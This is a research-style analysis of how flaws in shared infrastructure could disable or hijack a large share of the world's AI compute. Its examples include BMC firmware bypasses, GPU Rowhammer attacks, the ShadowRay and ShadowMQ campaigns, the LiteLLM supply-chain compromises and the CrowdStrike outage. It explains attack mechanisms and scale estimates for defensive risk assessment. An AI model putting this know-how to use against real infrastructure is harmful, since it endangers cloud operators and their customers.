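MegaRAC is AMI's firmware for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). SecurityWeek reports that AMI's BMCs are in millions of devices. Eclypsium published five flaws in MegaRAC in December 2022 and January 2023, and two more in July 2023, one of which let an attacker skip the login. AMI fixed that flaw, but Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* describes a later one with a similar effect, CVE-2024-54085.

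The BMC trusted requests from its own server, so an attacker elsewhere could disguise a request as one of these and become an administrator without a password. The attacker could then install malware, replace the firmware or put the server into a cycle of restarts that its operator could not stop. Eclypsium also warns of permanent damage from corrupted firmware or a voltage set too high. Such damage could keep a server offline for weeks while the owner waits for parts, whereas a crashed driver needs only a restart.

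Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in servers from Asus and ASRock Rack and in HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight Nvidia GPUs. Lenovo confirmed that its servers were affected too. The HPE machine's latest firmware at the time had the flaw, so even an operator who had installed every update was exposed.

The fix had to pass through several companies. AMI corrected the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5 of its firmware and sent the correction to server makers. Each maker then had to build it into its own firmware and notify its customers, who had to schedule downtime. Eclypsium adds that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware. This matters for AI clouds because they are growing fast. If computing power increases 2.5-fold in a year, 60% of it is less than a year old, and much of that could have arrived with flaws the operator had already fixed on its older machines.

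Censys' *July 2 Advisory* dates the disclosure to 11 March 2025. Eclypsium knew of no attacks at that point but thought an exploit would be easy to write. On 25 June, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official US record, shows that federal agencies had until 16 July to act. The listing is good evidence that somebody used the flaw, but it does not give the number of victims or mention AI clouds.

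### Supermicro's firmware

Supermicro, one of the largest makers of AI servers, has had comparable problems. In January 2025 it fixed CVE-2024-10237, a flaw reported by Nvidia's security researchers that let someone with administrator access to a BMC install altered firmware that still passed the digital signature check. Binarly, a firmware security company, found a way around the fix and disclosed it in September 2025 as CVE-2025-7937. It also disclosed a related flaw, CVE-2025-6198, which defeated both the signature check and the hardware feature meant to ensure that the BMC starts only genuine firmware.

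These flaws are less dangerous than AMI's for a server whose BMC is still secure, because the attacker must already have administrator access. They matter more once an attacker has that access, because an intruder who got in with a stolen password could use them to stay in after the operator changed it. Researchers also found a new flaw in each company's firmware after a fix, as they did in Nvidia's Container Toolkit.

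A 2019 experiment showed how firmware can carry an attack from one customer to the next. Eclypsium rented a Supermicro server from IBM's cloud, made a harmless change to the BMC's firmware and returned the machine. When the researchers rented the same server again, IBM had removed the extra user account they had created, but the altered firmware remained. IBM responded by rewriting the firmware of every returned server before renting it out again. This is a cheap defence against implants, but it only helps between customers, so it would not remove an intruder from a server that one AI lab rents for years.

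### Which clouds run which firmware

The main alternative to AMI's firmware is OpenBMC, an open-source project that the Linux Foundation took on in 2018 with Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft, IBM and Intel as founding members. Google uses it in its own servers. Meta has long maintained a separate version that grew out of the same early work. Amazon isolates the BMC behind its Nitro hardware. Dell's mainstream servers run Dell's own firmware, iDRAC, although SecurityWeek lists Dell among the companies that use AMI BMCs in some devices.

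Cloud companies seldom disclose the firmware of each server model, so only an upper limit on *S* for MegaRAC can be estimated. Google, Amazon and Meta owned about 48% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If none of them used MegaRAC, it could have run on at most 52%, and only if every other owner used it exclusively. If Microsoft avoided it too, the limit falls to 35%. The true share is probably well below both limits, because the remaining owners also buy servers from Dell and Supermicro. So a MegaRAC flaw alone could hardly have disabled most accelerators, even if attackers could have reached every vulnerable server.

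OpenBMC may become the larger monoculture. Nvidia has moved to firmware based on it for its Grace Blackwell servers, and AMI sells its own version. One mistake in the common code could then affect Google, Nvidia's customers and AMI's customers together. This has happened on a smaller scale with CVE-2021-39296, a flaw in OpenBMC with a CVSS score of 10.0 that also let attackers bypass the login. Because the code is public, each company can look for such mistakes and fix them without waiting for a supplier, but attackers can look for them too.

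Different firmware can also run on the same chip. Most BMCs use processors from one Taiwanese company, ASPEED. In 2019, an engineer at IBM disclosed CVE-2019-6260, a weakness in how two generations of these chips were set up, which could let software on the server read and change the BMC's memory. It affected systems with OpenBMC, AMI's firmware and Supermicro's, so clouds with different firmware suppliers could still have shared the flaw.

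### Getting to the controller

Operators are supposed to keep BMCs on a separate management network, away from the internet, but not all of them do. In March 2025, Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed systems that might have the flaw. In July, Censys counted 4,110 exposed devices that appeared to run MegaRAC, but could not tell which versions they had. Most were probably ordinary servers. Even if all 4,110 had been vulnerable servers with eight H100s each, they would have held about 33,000 H100s, or less than 0.2% of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

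The severity score barely reflects this difference in reach. Eclypsium used the older version of CVSS and rated the flaw 10.0 for a BMC on the open internet and 9.6 for one that attackers can reach only from a neighbouring network. A score of 9.6 still indicates severe damage, but to reach those BMCs an attacker would first have to break into each operator's management network.

Eclypsium says attackers could also exploit the flaw through the internal connection between a server and its BMC, an exposure the internet searches could not count. Someone who rents a whole server without a hypervisor may therefore be able to attack its BMC, unless the cloud blocks that connection, as Amazon's design can. This is a bigger worry for neoclouds, which rent out many such servers and rarely have custom hardware to protect them.

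Eclypsium describes a scenario in which an attacker who controls one BMC sends malicious commands to every other BMC on the same part of the management network and keeps all of those servers restarting. The attack could spread from one rented server to the whole data centre if the operator has not divided that network, but it might stop at a few dozen GPUs if each rack has its own closed segment.

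Neither case gives the attacker a path to another company's servers, but a single site can be very large. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1, built with servers from Supermicro and Dell, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. That is more than the 1% a hijacker would need in the extreme case. The hijacker would have to run useful work on the machines without SpaceXAI or its tenant Anthropic noticing, and hidden firmware does little to conceal that a few hundred thousand GPUs have stopped doing their owner's work. Staff on site could also disconnect the data centre from the internet. Causing an outage would be much easier than hijacking the machines.

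Backups within one company offer weaker protection. After its 2023 findings, Eclypsium noted that a provider's reserve data centres in other regions may contain the same flaws, although an attacker would still have to reach those regions.

### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Some flaws are in the hardware itself. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Each time a program opens a row, it slightly disturbs the rows beside it. If it opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, bits in the neighbouring rows can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. The usual rules about which programs may write to which parts of memory do not prevent this, because the program never opens the data it changes.

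Memory chips try to detect rows in heavy use and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers get past this by opening many decoy rows, which overload the detector. Many systems also have error correction, which stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. The version on Nvidia's workstation cards can repair one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three are wrong, it may mistakenly change the block to another wrong value without raising an alarm.

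Researchers had known for more than a decade that Rowhammer attacks could flip bits in ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that they also work on a separate graphics card. The attack flipped eight bits across four sections of memory on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A single flip could ruin an AI model if it hit the part of a weight that sets its size, because the weight then became enormous. Such flips cut the average accuracy of five image-recognition models from 71% to less than 0.1%. The attacker and the victim had to share the card, and error correction had to be off.

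The Hacker News (2025) reported that Nvidia responded by urging customers to switch on error correction. In *GPUHammer*, AMD likewise pointed to error correction for its GDDR6 cards. Lin and colleagues found that error correction on the A6000 slowed AI applications by 3% to 10% and reduced usable memory by about 6.5%. The same group at the University of Toronto later found two cloud providers that rented out such cards with error correction off by default, evidently for the speed.

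In April 2026, three new attacks went beyond corrupting data and took over the server. A GPU keeps tables in its own memory that determine which parts of memory each program may use. By flipping bits in these tables, a program can give itself access to all of the memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes the first two attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, which worked only if the IOMMU, which restricts the GPU's access to the server's memory, was off. The third, described in *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the GPU was allowed to change and that Nvidia's driver trusted. It still required error correction to be off.

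*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) removed that condition too. Earlier attacks opened the decoy rows as often as the rows that did the damage. GPUThor opens the damaging rows far more often than the decoys, and on an A6000 without error correction it caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land in the same block. With error correction on, this caused about one error an hour that the A6000 could not repair, and each stopped every program on the card until someone reset it.

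Lin and colleagues also used such errors to take over the server. Finding suitable bits took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes. Most of the usable errors required the IOMMU to be off, but one silent error worked even with it on. The researchers showed this takeover only on the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* attributes it to four types of card. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let the researchers turn on error correction.

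The attack can even use up a card's spare memory rows. The card replaces each damaged row with a spare, but each section of memory has only eight. In less than 18 hours, the attack caused a ninth unrepairable error in one section, and the A6000 reported itself as defective and qualified for replacement under Nvidia's warranty policy.

### Does it carry over to data-centre chips?

The accelerators that matter for *S* do not use GDDR6. Nvidia's H100 and its successors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks several memory layers close to the processor. The table shows how much the results have differed so far.

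| Hardware tested | Memory | Error correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 (GPUHammer) | GDDR6 | Off | 8 flips, ruined AI models |
| RTX A6000 (GPUBreach) | GDDR6 | Off | Takeover of the server |
| RTX A6000 (GPUThor) | GDDR6 | On | Takeover of the server |
| A100 (GPUHammer) | HBM2e | Only inside the memory chips | No flips |
| A30 (GPUThor) | HBM2 | Not specified | No flips |

GPUThor also failed on several newer Nvidia cards with the same type of memory (GDDR6), including the L4 and L40, which clouds use to run AI models.

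HBM can still suffer bit flips, however. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Osseiran and colleagues (2023) tested six HBM2 chips on circuit boards that gave them direct control of the memory, and found flips in every row they tested. In the most vulnerable row, bits flipped after each of its two neighbours had been opened about 14,500 times, which took 1.3 milliseconds. For the main measurements, the researchers turned off the chips' normal protections, refreshing and error correction. But they also found an undocumented defence in one chip and an access pattern that got past it. A related effect, which disturbs cells along a column instead of in neighbouring rows, appeared in all four HBM2 chips tested for *ColumnDisturb* (2025). Those tests left the memory without a refresh for one to four seconds, many times longer than in normal use.

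The physical weakness exists in HBM, but nobody has shown that a program running on a data-centre GPU can exploit it. None of these experiments covered HBM3 or HBM3e, the types in Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips. Both types have error correction inside the memory itself, which could hide single flips from an attacker, although Lin and colleagues think this makes attacks harder rather than impossible. From the A100 onwards, Nvidia's server chips can also confine an unrepairable error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for one customer to crash the others' programs. But GPU attacks went from eight flips to defeating error correction in little more than a year, so the failed attacks on the A100 and A30 offer little reassurance.

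A working attack on HBM might, unusually, affect accelerators beyond Nvidia's 65% share. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also use HBM, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it. The attacker would still have to work out how each accelerator arranges its memory and how each manufacturer's defences behave, so the attack would be more like several versions of one method than a single exploit that works on every accelerator.

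Repeating the attack across a fleet would also be slow. Weak cells are in different places on each chip, so an attacker would have to search every GPU separately. In the earlier example of a hijacker who rents one GPU on each of 25,000 shared servers at $75,000 an hour, a four-day search would cost $7.2 million. A government could pay that, but 25,000 jobs that only hammer memory for four days would be conspicuous, and error counters could reveal them. Labs that rent whole servers would again be mostly out of reach.

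### Meltdown and Spectre

Meltdown and Spectre, made public on 3 January 2018, are the clearest case of hardware flaws present in almost every cloud at once. Processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces of the work remain in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker could use timing measurements to read these traces and reconstruct someone else's data.

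Meltdown affected nearly all Intel processors made since 1995, and Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm. Clouds used almost no other processors, so *S* was close to 100%. *R* was high too, because anyone could rent space on a shared server and run a program there. Google's researchers used one form of Spectre to read a host's memory from inside a virtual machine. Meltdown mainly threatened customers separated only by containers or by an older kind of virtual machine.

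Both flaws let attackers read data but not change it, so neither could directly disable or hijack anything. Both were also slow. In its discoverers' tests, Meltdown read about 500 kilobytes per second, a rate at which copying a one-terabyte AI model would take 23 days. The model would also have to be in the server's main memory, since Meltdown could not read a GPU's. But passwords and encryption keys are much smaller, and an attacker could have used them to gain further access.

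Secrecy was mainly what kept the flaws from becoming a disaster. Google's Project Zero team reported Spectre to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017, and Meltdown soon afterwards. For seven months, chipmakers, operating system developers and the largest clouds worked on repairs without telling the public. Google later said that all its cloud services had protections by December. It had moved running virtual machines between servers during the work, so customers did not have to restart them. On the day the flaws were disclosed, Amazon said that all but a small single-digit percentage of its cloud servers were protected. For these companies, *U* was already low when most attackers learned of the flaws, and no mass exploitation followed.

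The companies had agreed to publish on 9 January, but the secret got out early because Linux is open source and its developers had to discuss the repair for Meltdown in public. Outsiders noticed that they were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December, an AMD engineer proposed exempting AMD's processors and gave a reason that pointed towards the flaw. The Register published a story about the flaw on 2 January, and the companies moved their announcement up to 3 January. Microsoft had to speed up restarts that it had planned for its cloud customers. Much of the software that AI clouds share is also open source, so a repair to it could give away a flaw in the same way.

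Secrecy also protected some clouds better than others. Smaller providers such as Scaleway and Packet got no early warning and had to pool what they knew after the news broke. The neoclouds could be in that position today. If a future flaw affected all accelerators and only Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle had repaired theirs before it became public, about 29% of the world's AI compute would still be vulnerable. That is too little for an outage of most accelerators, but enough for a hijacker in the extreme case.

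The repairs were also a shared risk. Intel's first updates to its processors' internal code made some machines restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing them.

A long period of secrecy works only if no attacker finds the flaw in the meantime. Three teams discovered Meltdown independently within months of each other, which suggests that it was partly luck that no attacker found it first. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding a flaw each month, they have a 30% chance of finding it within seven months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the seven-month chance rises to 79%.

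## Flaws in orchestration and model-serving software

A flaw that exists only in Nvidia parts can affect at most about 65% of the world's AI computing power. Much of the software above the driver isn't limited in this way, because it runs on every major type of chip. Linux, Kubernetes, PyTorch (the library in which most researchers write their models) and serving programs such as vLLM all run on servers with Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators. If a flaw were present on every accelerator's server (*S* = 100%), an attacker could compromise half of the world's accelerators by reaching 71% of them, if 71% of those were unpatched. With an Nvidia-only flaw, the attacker would have to reach 88% of Nvidia accelerators, and 88% of those would have to be unpatched.

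PyTorch and vLLM have separate code for each kind of chip, so a mistake in the code for Nvidia GPUs would not affect a TPU. But the code that handles users' requests and passes messages between machines is mostly the same for every kind of chip.

### Which schedulers the large operators use

Slurm, which comes from supercomputing, runs on more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers, according to Nvidia figures that The Stack quotes. Cherney and Nellis, writing for Reuters in April 2026, reported that Meta, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training. An OpenAI spokesperson told them that the company uses a different method, based on Google technology. This is presumably Kubernetes, which Google created. OpenAI said in 2021 that it was running Kubernetes on clusters of 7,500 machines. The neocloud CoreWeave runs Slurm on top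 of Kubernetes, so some of its customers depend on both.

The largest owners also have their own schedulers. Google runs its internal services on Borg, which is older than Kubernetes. Google's engineers applied lessons from Borg when designing Kubernetes but wrote it as a separate program, so a coding mistake in one is unlikely to exist in the other. Meta trained its Llama 3 models with an in-house scheduler called MAST.

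Google and Meta owned about 36% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If all of it ran on in-house schedulers, a Kubernetes flaw could affect at most 64% of the total, almost the same maximum as for a flaw in Nvidia parts. The true maximum is somewhat higher because Google's cloud customers also use Kubernetes, but clusters that run only Slurm reduce the share of compute actually exposed.

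Nvidia now owns SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, and promises to keep Slurm open source and to support clusters with a mix of hardware. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the US energy and defence secretaries that expressed alarm about the purchase, because both departments rely heavily on Slurm. The letter is about dependence on one supplier, but the purchase also matters for security. If someone corrupted Nvidia's software releases, the damage could now extend to clusters without any Nvidia chips. Slurm's code is public, which would make tampering easier for outsiders to notice.

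### Hijacked Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a Python program across many machines. OpenAI has used it to train its largest models. Anyone who can connect to Ray's job interface can submit and run a program without a password. This is listed as CVE-2023-48022, but Ray's maintainers do not consider it a flaw, because they designed Ray for closed networks and tell operators to provide the security themselves. There is no patched version, so *U* depends on how operators configure their networks.

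*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes two waves of attacks on clusters that operators had left open to the internet. When Lumelsky and Elbaz's company, Oligo, revealed the first wave in March 2024, attackers had already compromised thousands of servers and used them to mine cryptocurrency and steal passwords and data. By November 2025, the number of exposed servers had risen to more than 230,000, and a different group was hijacking them. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only an unspecified portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised.

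This is the nearest thing so far to a mass hijacking of AI compute. The second group used Ray's scheduling to spread to every machine in a cluster. It looked for Nvidia A100 GPUs in particular and limited its processor use to about 60%. It also hid its GPU use, so Ray's dashboard showed the chips as idle. The campaign may have started in September 2024, 14 months before the report. Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes. When the code-hosting site GitLab removed the attackers' account, they moved to GitHub within days.

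The attackers probably gained little AI computing power. An A100 is just under a third as fast as an H100, so the 230,000 exposed servers would have needed an average of nearly three A100s each to provide the 200,000 H100-equivalents of the extreme hijacking case. Many evidently had none, since the attackers' code rated a machine with eight ordinary processor cores as a very good find. The attackers also had to share the machines with rival criminals, and each group kept shutting down the others' programs.

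### One mistake in several companies' programs

A large model needs several GPUs, often on more than one machine, and the parts of the serving program on those machines constantly exchange messages. In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted such messages from anyone who could connect and unpacked them with pickle, a Python tool that can run any code the sender has put inside a message. An attacker who could connect could therefore take over the program.

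The same combination then appeared in serving programs from other companies. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular open-source alternative to vLLM, began with the words "Adapted from vLLM". Oligo Security named the pattern ShadowMQ, after ZeroMQ, the messaging library that all these programs used.

| Program | Developer | Response |
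|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle in October 2024 |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a newer, safe engine the default in May 2025 |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added a check on who sent each message in May 2025 |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle in June 2025 |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve (research software) | Microsoft | No fix by November 2025 |

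A cloud that chose SGLang as a backup for vLLM would have had the same flaw in both, which shows how β can stay above zero even when the software has different names and suppliers. The flaw was also hard to track with the usual tools, because each program's version of the flaw had its own CVE number or none at all. The fixes in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM came seven months after Meta's, and in the meantime anyone who understood Meta's change could have searched other projects for the same mistake. The severity ratings were also unclear, as The Hacker News (2025) lists two CVSS scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3.

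SGLang's developers list xAI, AMD, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and AWS among the organisations that have adopted it. As with the Container Toolkit, such a list doesn't show how many accelerators run the software.

Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working AI services. Many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, so this figure is an upper limit on the exposed serving programs it found, not a count of vulnerable ones, though one badly configured machine could be enough for a thief. The researchers demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Max Server but did not report any criminal use.

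### Malicious code in a trusted package

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. LiteLLM is a Python library that passes requests to AI models, and the malicious versions stole passwords and access keys. The attackers had first corrupted Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used, and this exposed LiteLLM's credentials.

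These versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, but for two hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). The longer figure fits the download numbers better. Users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or 68,000 times in 40 minutes, but PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone. Over the longer period, 119,000 downloads would be about 46% of normal installations. That matches PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the newest version rather than a specific older one.

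According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), the malicious code reached people who had never chosen LiteLLM because several other AI packages install it automatically. The second malicious version ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. On a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to start privileged programs on every machine. Because of a mistake by the attackers, the code started so many copies of itself that computers crashed, and engineers traced the crashes to LiteLLM. Without that mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

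Most of the damage came through the Trivy scanner. SOCRadar analysed records of stolen files from 2,188 organisations and found that for 95% of them, collection had begun before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. The files came mainly from the automated systems that companies use to build and test software. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* describes an archive of 433,909 files tied to 2,488 business domains. SOCRadar lists Nvidia and AWS among the organisations possibly exposed, but this does not confirm that attackers broke into either company. At least one break-in did happen. The European Union's computer emergency team concluded that attackers had used the Trivy stage to get into an AWS account of the European Commission.

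The project tightened its release process, but attackers succeeded again in October 2026. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a key that a developer had accidentally published in May. The team noticed the mistake but never cancelled the key. On 10 October, an attacker used it to obtain a token with full control over the project's code, then stole the identities of two engineers.

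Releases normally needed approval from a special account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker did so with two stolen identities. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the malicious version. A customer who checked the signature would therefore have found it valid. In March, the project's official container image had been safe because it used fixed versions of its components. This time the image also contained the attacker's code, and it remained available for two hours and 40 minutes.

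In a similar case in May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Mistral's Python package for using its models, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The same campaign corrupted more than 170 JavaScript packages.

### The program that manages the network

Training a large model also depends on the network that connects the GPUs. Many Nvidia clusters use a fast type called InfiniBand, and a program called Unified Fabric Manager (UFM) manages it. According to Nvidia's manual, the UFM server has a view of the whole network and controls how data is routed through every device on it. If an optional program is installed on each machine, the server can also replace the firmware of network cards remotely.

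Nvidia fixed five flaws in UFM in August 2026. *NVIDIA Security Updates Fix UFM and DGX Spark Flaws* (Son, 2026) reports that the worst, CVE-2026-24170, had a CVSS score of 8.8 and could let an attacker run code and gain higher privileges. Another flaw came from an encryption key that was the same in every copy of the program. Nobody has confirmed an attack that used any of the five.

According to stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026), the worst flaw affected all earlier releases in four branches of UFM. An operator running version 6.19.0, the oldest that NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* recommends for its more secure settings, would have been vulnerable. The attacker had to be on a neighbouring network. It is unclear whether they also needed a login, because NVIDIA's description mentions an authenticated user but the severity score is based on an attacker with no privileges.

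Operators can keep a second UFM server ready, but if it runs the same version, it has the same flaws. A UFM crash might do little harm at first, because InfiniBand switches keep the routes they already have. An attacker who controlled UFM could change those routes and cut the GPUs off from each other, which would stop a training run even though every GPU still worked.

UFM flaws cannot affect most of the world's accelerators in practice. Google, Amazon and Oracle, which owned about 42% of AI compute at the end of 2025, mainly use other kinds of network, and so does SpaceXAI's Colossus 1.

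### Reaching a closed training cluster

The hijacked Ray clusters were open to the internet, which a frontier lab's training cluster should not be. An attacker would normally have to be inside such a cluster's network already to exploit ShadowMQ or the UFM flaws against it. These flaws may therefore have a high *S* but a very low *R*. When SemiAnalysis tested AI clouds, it found that some operators do make mistakes, but the largest developers have more staff and more reason to catch them.

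An intruder on one machine in a cluster could soon control many, because Ray, the serving programs affected by ShadowMQ and the network manager were all designed to trust nearby machines. One site as large as Colossus 1 might be enough for a hijacker in the extreme case, but an attacker would have to get into more than 30 separate clusters of that size to disable half of the world's accelerators.

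A corrupted package could get into a closed network because the owner brings it in, but it reaches only those who install it before someone removes it. The 119,000 downloads of LiteLLM in March were about 0.7% of a normal week's installations, and a training run that had started earlier would have kept its old copy. LiteLLM also usually runs on ordinary servers that send requests to a model, not on the GPU machines. The October attacker seems to have wanted access to models more than control of chips, since Jensen and Wang found that the search for further credentials focused on keys for AI companies' services.

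The greater danger to closed clusters is that an attacker could use stolen credentials to corrupt software that does run on them. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, for example, customers installed malicious code as part of a genuine update. The files that SOCRadar attributes to Nvidia contained 153 passwords, keys or other secrets, though there is no evidence that any of them would have let someone publish a driver.

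## What the 2024 CrowdStrike outage shows

On 19 July 2024, a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, with no attacker involved. The computers belonged to thousands of separate organisations, which makes the outage the closest precedent for a sudden failure across many AI clouds. The main difference is that the outage affected only Windows computers, while AI servers mostly run Linux.

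### How one file crashed the machines

On Windows, part of CrowdStrike's security agent, the Falcon sensor, is a kernel driver that loads early in start-up so that it can catch malware that starts later. New versions of the sensor go through long testing, including Microsoft's certification. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small "channel files" that describe new attack patterns for the sensor to look for, several times a day according to its *Technical Details on Today’s Outage* (2024). These files contain data, not code, and Microsoft's certification can cover only the files that exist when the sensor is certified.

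CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to sensor version 7.11, released in February 2024. This version could monitor named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange messages. The new feature's definition listed 21 inputs for the sensor to compare with the patterns in a channel file, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every early channel file had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never had to read the missing input.

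The file that CrowdStrike released on 19 July had a specific pattern in that position. A program called the Content Validator checks each file before release, but it used the definition with 21 inputs, so it passed the file. On customers' machines, the sensor then looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20 and read whatever came next in memory, which is called an out-of-bounds read. The sensor treated what it found as a memory address, but the address was invalid, so using it caused a crash. An ordinary program with this error usually crashes alone, but a driver in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

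A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash. Releasing the file to a few machines first would have limited the damage, but CrowdStrike sent it to all its Windows customers at once. Customers who chose to stay on a slightly older version of the sensor were also exposed, because every version from 7.11 onwards used the file. An AI cloud that delays new versions of its software can be exposed in the same way if the supplier also sends out data that takes effect immediately.

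The flaw could crash a computer but could not have given anyone control of it. CrowdStrike says the flaw did not let anyone write to memory addresses of their choice, and that outside reviewers confirmed this.

### Seventy-eight minutes and ten days

The faulty file was available from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, and computers that were offline for those 78 minutes were not affected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the 8.5 million affected devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines.

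Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, because the driver loads so early. GeekWire describes the fix as starting each machine in Windows' safe mode and deleting the file, which someone often had to do by hand. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by then.

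Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages, produced the best estimate of the cost. Its *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. The outage disrupted 124 of them, including all the airlines. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $44 million per affected company, ranging from $6 million for manufacturers to $143 million for airlines. Health care companies lost the most in total, $1.94 billion, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike-Microsoft Outage To Cost $44M Per Fortune 500 Company*. The worldwide cost must have been higher, because the estimate leaves out smaller companies, other countries and indirect losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the losses, and Gorelick (2024) reports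 that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter also expected most of the damage to be uninsured.

The outage hit less than 1% of Windows machines but disrupted a quarter of the largest US companies. Microsoft attributes this to CrowdStrike's use by many businesses that run critical services. An airline whose check-in computers fail cannot easily switch to unaffected computers elsewhere. Accelerators are more interchangeable, so losing a random 1% of them would probably do little harm. Losing the 1% that a leading developer was using for its main training run would be worse for that developer, but it could resume the run if it had saved its progress and could rent other chips.

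Recovery might also be faster in an AI cloud. Parametrix found that companies relying on physical computers took longer to recover than those using cloud infrastructure. Staff can repair crashed AI servers remotely through their baseboard management controllers.

### Linux escaped this time

CrowdStrike's Linux and macOS sensors did not use the faulty file, so those systems were unaffected, which spared much of the internet. Parametrix monitors about 6,000 technology companies, which mostly run Linux on their cloud machines. Around 300 of them report a service interruption on a normal working day. On the day of the outage, 700 did, so the increase was about 7% of the companies monitored. Some earlier cloud outages had led more than 1,000 to report interruptions. Parametrix therefore warns insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike outage alone when they model failures at cloud providers.

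But Linux can fail this way too, and CrowdStrike's sensor had already crashed Linux servers that spring. It's FOSS recounts a user's report that CrowdStrike had pushed an update incompatible with the current version of Debian, a common type of Linux, and taken down a fleet of servers. TechSpot's *CrowdStrike also broke Debian and Rocky Linux earlier this year* dates this to April. Its claim that "all Debian Linux servers" crashed is an exaggeration, because the account comes from one organisation. If the account is accurate, a central update from a security company can disable many Linux machines at once.

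In May, a different problem crashed servers running the sensor after their owners upgraded to Rocky Linux 9.4. A Red Hat support notice describes the same kind of crash on the company's own closely related system. The crash involved eBPF, a Linux technology that lets other companies' programs run inside the kernel after an automatic safety check. Red Hat's crash log shows that the failure occurred in the kernel's own code for this check, while it was examining a program from the sensor. The flaw was therefore in a shared component of eBPF, which CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, presents as the way Linux is reducing its reliance on outside kernel drivers.

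These crashes began when an operator started a new kernel, so different companies would have run into them at different times. An operator who tried the upgrade on one server would have seen the problem before upgrading the rest.

Such crashes continued after 2024. Simpson (2025), in *Kernel Panics Caused by CrowdStrike Falcon Sensor on Rocky Linux*, links the sensor's kernel module to memory corruption that crashed servers while they were running containers, which many AI clouds do constantly. Other companies' agents can cause similar crashes. Red Hat's *Kernel panic after executing iput() observed while using "wiz-sensor" or similar applications* reports crashes on machines in Kubernetes-based clusters, most often with the sensor made by Wiz, a security company. Neither report describes a simultaneous failure at several cloud companies.

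### Which security agents AI clouds run

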